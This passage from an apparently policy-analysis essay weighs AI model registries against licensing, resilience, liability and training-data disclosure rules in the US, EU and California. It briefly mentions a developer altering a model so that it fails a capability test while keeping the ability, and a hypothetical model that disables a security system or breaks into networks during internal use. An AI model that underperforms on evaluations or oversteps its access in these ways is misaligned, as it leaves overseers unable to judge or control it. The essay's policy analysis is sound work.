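| Architecture | Transformer with a mixture of experts, 90 layers; takes in text, images and audio, produces text; can search outside documents |
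| Hardware | One rented cluster with a capacity of 5 × 10^19 operations a second; name of the cloud provider |
| Security | Encrypted parameters, which 40 employees can access; name of the security standard followed |
| Evaluations | Solved 31 of 40 hacking exercises; outside testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts |
| Functions | Answers questions, writes text and software |
| Monitoring | Software flags suspected misuse; staff review each case within 24 hours and report serious ones to the authorities |

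An official reading this would know whom to call in an emergency and where to serve legal papers. She could also check the figures against one another. With 200 billion active parameters and 60 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so about 4.8 × 10^25, or 40 per cent of the total, probably went into later training such as reinforcement learning. That estimate is rough because the design allows an error of 10 per cent in the computation and 5 per cent in the token count. The true figure for later training could be between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25.

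The hardware field allows another check. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, the declared cluster would need about 69 days for the whole job. If Larkmoor had declared a cluster a tenth of the size, the job would have taken nearly two years, and the official would have good reason to ask where else the company had trained the model.

The report's summary lists data provenance among the facts a registry should hold, but its detailed recommendation covers only the amount and type of data, not its sources. The report explains that developers guard their sources from competitors and fear lawsuits over them. Hadfield's 2026 version does include the sources.

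The evaluation field has a larger gap, because developers would have to report the tests they had run but would not have to run any. A company that had tested nothing could truthfully leave the field empty. The registry deliberately omits the data centre's location because McKernon and colleagues feared sabotage and espionage if the entries leaked. They cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, discovered in 2015.

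Updates could also leave out large increases in training compute. If Larkmoor used another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, roughly what outside researchers estimate for all of GPT-4's training, its total would rise by 17 per cent and it might have to report only a new version name. Because the design measures each increase from the family's most capable version, three successive 17 per cent increases would raise the total by almost 60 per cent without triggering a full entry. The twice-yearly correction should catch this, though possibly months late. Legislators could fix this by measuring increases from the last full entry instead.

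The registry would be of limited use to someone harmed by a product. A patient who got dangerous advice from a medical chatbot would first have to find out which model it ran on, and the basic entry doesn't list the products other companies have built on a model.

### Enforcement through customers

Hadfield and colleagues wanted to make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and McKernon and colleagues made this ban the main means of enforcement. Businesses would have to check that any model they used was registered if it had to be, and could be fined if they didn't. Fines on the developer, either a daily sum or a share of annual turnover, would be secondary.

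The main reason to fine businesses that buy from unregistered developers is that a small public office can't watch a whole market. If banks, hospitals and phone makers risked a fine, their lawyers would ask for proof of registration before signing a contract. Employers already have to check that new staff are allowed to work in the country, and banks have to check who their customers are. Developers would also stand to lose more. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose $5 million if 1 per cent of its sales went elsewhere, many times what a full year of New York's daily fines would cost it. Hadfield points out that the rule would also reach foreign developers, who would have to register to sell to American businesses.

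However, confidentiality makes it harder for customers to check whether a developer has complied. If a hospital looks up a model and finds no entry, either the developer has broken the law or the model falls below every threshold, and the figures that would show which is true may be secret. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or doesn't need to be. That would probably work between large companies with lawyers, but it would be less help to a small business using an app whose maker won't say which model it runs on.

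A customer can also confirm only that an entry exists, so this kind of enforcement would get developers to file but would not make the filings accurate. It would not affect a company that keeps a model for itself, since no customer would check for an entry.

Open-weight models complicate registration further, because a business can download one without dealing with the developer. Hadfield leaves open whether the business should have to check the registry before using such a model internally. She thought the question could wait because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. In 2024, however, the largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4.

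### Whether an agency could run the registry

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed registration alongside disclosure, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They raised many doubts about the registry, even though one of the eleven authors, Cuéllar, was among its original proponents.

A technical objection to registration is that its criteria may not track risk. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy that better algorithms can quickly make obsolete. Models also gain abilities after release, so a model that officials rightly left off the register might later belong on it. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) goes further and calls individual models a poor target for regulation, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software.

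Hadfield answers that the threshold is meant to mark the point beyond which the government doesn't know what companies are building, not the point where danger begins. This reply is reasonable as long as officials use the registry only to gather information. It fails once they also use the registry to decide whose models to restrict, because they would then need criteria that track risk.

Guha and colleagues also worry that a registry could have too many entries. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when they wrote, and registering even 1 per cent of those would mean 1,200 entries. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP largely avoids this problem, since few companies can afford such a run. The lower threshold for high-risk fields could bring it back. A model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about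 2.1 trillion tokens. If someone showed that it helped beginners carry out cyberattacks, its developer would have to register it. Many small models may now meet that test, and some of their developers are volunteers or university groups. Guha and colleagues point out that much of what outsiders know about AI comes from open models, so burdening the people who study them could leave the government knowing less.

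Checking entries would take more staff than receiving them. An official can do the arithmetic on Larkmoor's computation in a few minutes, but confirming its hacking score would require access to the model and people able to test it. Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators would have either, and note that officials have been reluctant to punish breaches even of the long-established rules on registering clinical trials. New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), a little over three months before the registration duty takes effect.

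Supporters reply that a government would acquire the expertise by running a registry, and McKernon and colleagues would keep the work inside government for that reason. This is somewhat circular, because the agency would need expertise to judge the filings it was supposed to learn from. It could still start with the simpler checks, as long as nobody treated a registry entry as a verified account of the model.

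Some developers would try to avoid registering. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit, and an AI developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Guha and colleagues add that a company might alter a model so that it failed a test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect. Using several thresholds makes evasion harder but doesn't solve this second problem. Avoidance may sometimes serve the law's purpose, if the developer builds a less dangerous model.

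It is also unclear which agency should be in charge. The 2023 essay suggested the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments, and Guha and colleagues note that no single agency has authority over all uses of AI. The problem may be easier to solve among the states. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that already exists for financial regulation.

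Guha and colleagues would rather start with reports of accidents and other harmful events, which take less technical capacity to collect. But they acknowledge that an agency receiving two reports has to know whether they concern the same model, and that a registry would supply the models' names. Their preferred policy therefore partly supports a very short registry, perhaps with just the first two rows of the Larkmoor entry.

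### When a registry becomes a licence

Guha and colleagues point out that many registration schemes require the government's approval, which in effect makes the registrar a licensor. Hadfield includes pesticides among the products that companies must register, as a precedent for registering models. But Guha and colleagues cite pesticide registration as effectively a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether to approve each pesticide after weighing its costs and benefits.

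A model registry could change in a similar way because of how its supporters would enforce it. If businesses may not use unregistered models, an agency that removes a model from the registry closes most of the market to it. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed removal as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. That is compatible with registration, since any developer could avoid the penalty by telling the truth. In a 2026 paper, Hadfield proposes an "off-switch" that would let the agency also act on risk. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, the agency could suspend registrations and quickly halt the use of the models concerned. Customers' software might check a model's status with every request.

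An agency with that power could withdraw permission much as a licensing authority does, even if it had to accept every first filing. Hadfield doesn't define how serious the risk would have to be or how a developer could appeal. A mistake would also harm customers, such as a hospital whose software stopped working overnight.

McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and compulsory off-switches among the measures it could support. They would also make evaluations a condition of registration once reliable ones exist. The scheme would still be registration if developers only had to run the evaluations and report the results, but it would become licensing if their models had to pass.

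China's registry has moved in this direction. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and the UK, reports that the registry began with algorithmic services, such as those that recommend content, and later added generative AI. A national safety standard issued in 2025 is now, in practice, the benchmark for registering a large model. By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. A filing system can therefore acquire substantive tests within a few years, though courts and legislatures could stop American officials who tried the same thing.

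Some Western proposals include a move from registration to permission from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes beginning with notice to the government, making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part, and ending with only developers who submit to oversight being allowed to train potentially risky models. In New York, Spangler reports, Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". This was a remark, not a bill, but she made it before the registration duty took effect.

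American company law moved from requiring permission to requiring only registration. In the early United States, people who wanted to form a corporation generally needed a special act of the state legislature. During the nineteenth century, the states replaced this with general laws that let founders incorporate by filing the required papers. In many states today, the official who receives the papers must accept any filing that meets the formal requirements, whatever she thinks of the business.

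Legislators could write the same rule into a model registry. Registration would take effect on filing, the agency could reject an entry only for missing or false information, and it would need a court order to suspend a registration because of risk. Turning the registry into a licensing system would probably take a new law, but the government would lose much of the speed that makes Hadfield's off-switch attractive.

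## The case against both

Some critics would oppose even a registry that could never refuse an entry, and others would think it a waste of effort. Some computer scientists doubt that any government can control for long who trains powerful models. Advocates of open-source software fear what a few companies would do with that control. Free-market writers want the law to punish harmful acts rather than regulate the tools. Most of these critics were responding to licensing proposals, however, and several support the kind of disclosure a registry would require.

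### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University raised the practical objection in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a post on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, begins with the point that a malicious developer could train a model without a licence. To catch such a developer, the government would have to monitor data centres for large training jobs. Monitoring works only while a dangerous model needs a large data centre, and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling.

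Between 2012 and 2019, they report, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $1 million in eight and a half years. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, that run would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, and bulk buyers pay less. Once thousands of organisations can afford such a run, officials would have to monitor far more computers and get other governments to do the same. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has called the surveillance this would take "Orwellian", according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

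Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most, but those years may be worth having if people use them to prepare. A regulator could examine a dangerous ability when it first appears, in the most expensive models, and accept that cheaper models will have it later. The cost argument shows that a licence can't keep an ability scarce permanently, which is a weaker conclusion than their title suggests.

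Opponents also argue that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of apps ran on the same few models, one security flaw could expose all of them, and a job applicant who scored poorly on one model might be rejected by every employer using it. A few providers would also have great influence over what people can say to a chatbot and which opinions it passes on to them.

A licence could shut out competitors even if it is unenforceable. A start-up with investors and customers would obey the law, while a criminal group would not, so the licence could reduce the number of honest competitors without stopping the dishonest ones.

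Neither argument much weakens the case for registration. A registry isn't meant to keep models scarce, so it can be useful even if criminals stay off it, and it gives no company a right that others lack. Sixteen days after the post against licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor demanded compulsory transparency reports from generative AI companies in the same newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. A Hoover Institution paper similarly accepts that countries can govern how people use AI within their borders, but argues that no country alone can decide which AI abilities exist, because the research is public and the chips are on sale. A country would not need that power to register whoever sells models there.

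### Whether restricting models would leave society defenceless

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks a licensing system that worked would be worse than one that failed. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that had tentatively suggested licences. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that its maker can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. A regulator that wanted such a guarantee would have to stop people from getting the model's parameters and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

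People inside the few companies that held the parameters could still use the model for anything, including building a better one. If AI became extremely powerful, those companies might become stronger than governments. Rival companies, states and criminals would have reason to steal the parameters or bribe someone who had access. Howard thinks strict rules would be a tolerable nuisance if progress stalled, but disastrous if AI became the most powerful technology in history, the possibility that worries the supporters of licensing.

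Howard would rather give security researchers, biologists and everyone else full access to the models, so that many people could look for threats and build defences. The case for this depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same model. In software they may well, because someone who finds a flaw can often fix it in days and send the fix to every user. In biology, someone who identifies a new pathogen still has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and a single attacker may be enough to start an epidemic. Howard also thought society had plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Progress since 2023 makes that forecast hard to rely on, but also makes his worry about who holds the parameters more pressing.

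Licensing need not lead to the world he describes, since a regulator could approve open release for any model below some level of danger. But he is right that an open-weight model could never pass a test that required lasting safeguards, because anyone can remove them by fine-tuning.

Registration avoids most of this. A developer could register an open-weight model and publish its parameters on the same day. Howard himself supports rules requiring developers to disclose how they built their models and datasets, which he compares to nutrition labels on food.

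He argues that volunteers could train a model together over the internet on the chips in their gaming computers, and this enforcement problem could apply to a registry. If each chip contributed 2 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.9 million chips working without a break for a month, even ignoring slow home connections. Volunteers could hardly organise that in secret. At 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold that McKernon and colleagues suggested for high-risk fields, about 1,900 chips would be enough. The objection is therefore weak against a registry of the largest runs but much stronger against one that tries to cover small, specialised models.

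### Punishing harmful uses instead

Thierer (2025) would mostly leave developers alone and punish people who do harm with AI. He told a House subcommittee that European regulation treats innovators as guilty until proven innocent, and that American computing flourished because Congress chose a light touch in the 1990s. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, so he would let states prosecute harmful uses under laws that apply to everyone. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* calls this position "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing law and helps the industry regulate itself.

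Thierer's testimony supports some federal oversight of frontier models. He asked Congress to override state laws on these models, partly on the grounds that state officials lack technical expertise and classified intelligence. He said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and CAISI, the federal testing centre within it, should oversee the models' safety, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. His plan would override New York's registry. It might allow a short federal filing with CAISI, although he dislikes paperwork in general and thinks it favours large firms.

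Other market liberals focus on what officials would do with the power to approve models. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) predicts delay, uncertainty and political interference, and recommends collaborative testing at CAISI instead. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that even developers with full access to their own models can't eliminate false answers, so a government certificate would give a false sense of security. This objection is stronger against a promise of perfect safety than against a narrower test, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen.

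These critics' best evidence comes from June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. On 12 June, Amazon warned the White House that those safeguards could be bypassed. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule too complex to apply and withdrew both models worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

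Ten days before Amazon's warning, President Trump had signed the order that made pre-release review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the Cato Institute article *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) objects that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models dangerous or what would make them safe. Officials relied on verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Londoño thinks this was in some ways worse than formal licensing, under which an agency would have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also describe the voluntary system as licensing in practice.

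The episode supports the market liberals' fear of official discretion, but not the idea that having no licensing law prevents it, since no such law existed when Anthropic's models went offline. Londoño therefore asks Congress for a statute with clear criteria, limited to significant risks, and with checks on the regulators. This goes well beyond relying on existing law, though Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) also welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers.

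A registry would not have contributed to the shutdown, since the government learned of the flaw from another company. But it could give officials early notice of models they might want to block using some other power. Legislators could reduce that danger by restricting how agencies may use the entries.

### Duties without a licence

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, wants more regulation than Thierer or Londoño, but no licences. He makes the case in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), drawing on his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters originally got their licences on the understanding that they would serve the public, for example by carrying diverse voices. Over time the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop these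 obligations, but the broadcasters kept their frequencies. In Wheeler's account, the licences gave companies economic power, which they used to gain political power.

A radio licence has to exclude other broadcasters because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. An AI regulator, however, could license every developer that passed its tests, so a licence to train would not automatically create a monopoly, although expensive tests could leave few holders. Wheeler's history better supports the claim that companies weaken their obligations over time, and they could do the same to duties that came without a licence.

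Wheeler proposes a new federal agency that would set and enforce standards for everyone offering AI, whatever the size of their models. The standards would address a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on the radio signals it gave off, although its manufacturer didn't need a licence to make toys. Before selling electronic devices, makers must generally have them certified under FCC rules, or test them and declare that they comply. Such standards can therefore include a check before release without giving anyone an exclusive right.

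Wheeler's argument does not count against registration, and an agency enforcing duties on large developers would need to know who they were. But he points out that registration would miss a lot. The FCC once traced a pirate radio station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up because good models are free to download.

### Preparing for models that nobody can contain

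If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments could focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm from attacks and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get AI tools to find weaknesses in their own computers, and security experts would earn rewards for reporting flaws. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order would screen customers' requests, and governments would track dangerous materials.

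Kapoor and Narayanan argue that computer security has already survived the spread of automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. For years, anyone has been able to download these tools for free, but defenders have got more out of them than attackers because they have deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, with teenagers able to bring down leading shopping sites. They also contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around, so controls would have to become stricter as the technology spread. They challenge supporters of controls to say at what point they would stop tightening them.

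Their objection to "extraordinary" intervention depends on three features:

- it acts on harms that people predict and that have not yet occurred;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of making law.

A licensing act passed by Congress would have the first two. The export controls on Fable arguably had all three. A registration act would be precautionary but would restrict developers very little. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the measures on which they agree with people who fear AI more.

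In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan broadened the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and expect very capable models to remain widely available. They argue that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central", with alignment, the effort to make models pursue the right aims, as one defence among several. The case for resilience therefore no longer depends on doubts about how powerful AI will be. Jackson's RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), adds an economic reason for resilience, which is that a country keeps only the benefits of AI that remain after it pays for accidents and misuse.

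*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, goes further and warns that restricting models hinders defence by using up money and attention that should go into repairing software and strengthening infrastructure. It cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so everyone would soon have a model like Mythos. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

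The cut shows neglect, but not that controls caused it. A licensing office for a few companies would probably cost far less than $700 million, and it could charge the companies, as New York plans to. The Mythos case also suggests that restriction can help defenders. Anthropic first gave the model only to a group of infrastructure companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right. If open models are six to nine months behind, defenders have roughly that long to make such fixes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats resilience as an addition to rules on models.

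The main weakness of resilience is that it depends on government to deliver it. A licence needs one office and the cooperation of a few companies, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and coordination among many agencies, companies and local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the federal government is bad at delivering this kind of program, and think this explains why officials find controls tempting. A registry could help defenders decide which repairs are urgent, such as those to a hospital's computers, by giving them earlier notice of a model with strong hacking abilities, but they would still have to make the repairs.

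### Liability, sector regulators and antitrust law

Critics of licensing also want to use laws that already exist, starting with liability. Howard thinks whoever misuses a general-purpose tool should answer for it, and that its maker should do so only if it was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, would have courts decide negligence with the Hand formula, named after an American judge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

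B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Zhang prefers the marginal version, which applies to one additional precaution at a time. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. It prevents an expected loss of 0.006 × $500 million, or $3 million a year, so a developer that left it out would be negligent.

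Liability can influence a company before anyone gets hurt, as long as the company could pay for the damage. But a victim would first have to find out whom to sue, and a court would need evidence of what the developer knew. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident to EU regulators, partly because of uncertainty about what the law required. Registration and incident reports would make lawsuits easier to bring. Zhang, writing about harmful or false chatbot answers rather than catastrophes, rejects licences but supports transparency, audits and ways of tracing AI output.

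Sector regulators can address harms that a compute threshold would miss. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis detection tool made by the company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A medical regulator could demand better trials of such a tool, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single agency for all AI would duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. Sector rules are weaker when one general model serves many industries or is used by a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises.

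Antitrust law addresses the concentration that Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard fear. Zhang wants authorities to use it, along with other rules that apply to every technology, against anticompetitive conduct by AI companies. Antitrust law would do nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon, but it does offer a useful precedent for a filing duty with a short delay. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal have to go to court.

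### When the harm begins inside the developer

Howard's case for regulating only use depends on his claim that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model merely turns some numbers into others. A Lawfare article replies that governing how people use frontier systems isn't enough. The Carnegie Endowment paper that favours regulating large developers as companies also warns that rules on use could miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development.

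If a model disabled a security system or broke into someone else's network while only its developer was using it, rules on selling AI or applying it in medicine would not yet apply, and damages paid afterwards could not undo a catastrophe.

Supporters of use-based rules can reasonably answer that employees who give a model a task are using it. Legislators could make this explicit, so that the company has duties from the first day of internal use. But officials can't enforce those duties on a model they don't know exists, so someone would have to notify them. Use-based rules would therefore lead to something close to registration, though not to licensing.

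How urgent oversight is depends partly on what unreleased models can do. Kapoor and colleagues report that when AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, reviewers rejected their papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. Outsiders can test a company's best internal model only if the company lets them or the law requires it. A registry would help only if developers had to file before training or internal use began, and the design by McKernon and colleagues does not require that.

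## The case for a public record of training data

The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would record the size of a model's training data but not its sources. Authors, publishers, photographers and musicians care mostly about the sources. A novelist who thinks a developer copied her books must first show that it did, and the evidence is on the developer's servers. Until she knows, she can't sue with much confidence or ask for payment. Similarly, a publisher trying to sell a licence can't tell whether the developer already has its text.

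American courts order AI developers to hand over records only after a copyright owner has filed a plausible lawsuit and paid lawyers to pursue it. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, slightly exaggerates when she says, in her office's *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*, that creators have no way to find out whether a model learned from their work.

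Privacy advocates similarly complain that a person can ask a company what data it holds about her, but she has to know which companies to ask. European data protection law covers personal data that companies scrape from the web to train models, as regulators confirmed in draft guidelines in July 2026 (described in Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026)). Researchers want to know which languages and groups the data cover poorly, since a model will probably serve those people worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that people need such facts to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

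### A list, a summary or an answer on request

Suppose a developer trains a model on an archive of web pages, a newspaper's back issues and 200,000 books. An itemised list would name every page, article and book. A summary by source would describe the three collections, perhaps in a paragraph each. Under a system of individual queries, the developer would publish nothing, but would have to tell a novelist, if she asked, which of her books it had used.

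An itemised list helps the most people, including owners who suspected nothing, but it takes the most work to compile and reveals the most to competitors. A summary takes little work, but the novelist would learn from it only that the data included books. An answer to her query would settle the matter for her, but researchers and the public would learn nothing from it. The EU and California have chosen summaries, while members of Congress have proposed both itemised lists and answers to individual queries.

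### The European template

The EU's rule applies to every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, including small companies and developers of open-weight models. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for notification. By the time it releases a model, a provider must publish a summary of the training data, using an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form and the reasons for it. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the provider must update it every six months if it trains the model further on data that change what the summary should say.

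The form asks for the amount of text, images, audio and video in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top range covers anything above that. A provider with 15 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one with 60 trillion.

The questions about sources vary with the kind of data:

- **Public datasets.** The provider must name and link to each "large" one, meaning a dataset with more than 3 per cent of all the public-dataset material of its type, such as text. It describes the rest in general terms.
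- **Licensed data.** The provider says only whether it has bought licences from owners, and for what type of material.
- **Other private datasets.** It names the main ones if they are already publicly known.
- **Websites it crawled itself.** It names its crawlers, describes how they behaved, gives the dates and lists the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
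- **User data and synthetic data.** It says whether it trained on its customers' data, and names any model on the market whose output it used for training.

The provider must also explain how it respected owners' requests not to use their work, and how it removed illegal material.

The 3 per cent rule helps someone studying the data as a whole more than it helps an author. At most 33 datasets of any one type can each exceed 3 per cent of the total. If a provider took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, a dataset would need more than 300 billion tokens to count as large, or about 2.3 million books at roughly 130,000 tokens each. A collection of 200,000 pirated novels would contain about 26 billion tokens, so the provider would not have to name it.

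The domain list is also incomplete, because it leaves out pages collected by someone other than the developer. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. Many developers start from these copies, which count as public datasets. A website owner could look up her site in Common Crawl's index, but only if the developer had said which edition it used.

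The Commission recommends that providers tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular site that is missing from the list, but this is voluntary. The EU's AI Office will check whether a provider filled in the form properly, but not whether it used any particular work.

The European Federation of Journalists objects in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) that the form is too vague to help authors enforce copyright, as it was meant to. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, warns in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that a company might present a new model as an update of an old one to get the extra time.

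### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022, even for free. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the act's main requirements. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed them. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The act exempts some systems, such as those used only for security or for operating aircraft.

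AB 2013 goes further than the EU in requiring developers to disclose the sources or owners of licensed data, but it has no official form and requires no list of domains. A developer can arguably satisfy it by naming "publicly available internet data" as a source. The act sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

### The bills in Congress

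The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let a copyright owner get a subpoena, a legal order to produce records, without suing first. She would have to swear to a good-faith belief that an AI developer had trained a model on her work. If her papers were in order, a court clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge first weighing her evidence. The developer would have to hand over copies of her works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty. She could ask only about her own works, would have to keep the answer confidential, and could face sanctions for asking in bad faith. Publishers Weekly's *Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent* (2025) compares the procedure to one that owners already use against internet piracy.

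If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise. The developer could still argue that the copying was lawful. The bill doesn't require developers to keep records of their training data. A developer that had deleted its records could reply that it had nothing to hand over, and the bill is unclear about whether that would count as failing to comply.

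The *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024*, a U.S. House bill, would have required developers to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, 30 days before offering a system to consumers. The Register would have published the notice in an online database. Each notice would have contained a "sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works" in the training data. This could mean either a list of titles or a description of collections, and the bill left the choice to later regulations.

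In February 2026, Adam Schiff, now in the Senate, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a successor to the bill Schiff had sponsored in the House. The U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026) calls for a summary of "each" copyrighted work, which is much closer to an itemised list. But it covers only works that the owner has registered with the Copyright Office, plus certain old sound recordings. Professional publishers and record companies register routinely, but most people who post photographs or essays online never do. The bill's supporters include the Authors Guild, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Industry Association of America, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026).

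The CLEAR Act would require the notice 30 days before any commercial use of a model, including use inside the developer's own company. The Act would therefore reveal some models earlier than the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed, which would reveal them only at public release.

To see how much these rules would help an owner, suppose an illustrator posts drawings on her own small website and a developer's crawler copies them.

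| Rule or bill | What she could learn | If the developer doesn't comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Which crawlers the developer ran and when; probably not that her site was among those it copied | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| AB 2013 | The general sources of the data, and whether they include copyrighted work | Probably a state lawsuit | In force since January 2026; under challenge in court |
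| TRAIN Act | Whether the developer used her drawings, and which ones | Presumption that it copied them | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 and the House in January 2026 |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Possibly an entry for her drawings, depending on the regulations | Penalty of at least $5,000 | Expired with the last Congress |
| CLEAR Act | An entry for each drawing she had registered | At least $5,000 per missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year; a court could also stop the use | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |

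The House version is with the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *TRAIN Act* (2026). Both current bills will expire unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What developers have published

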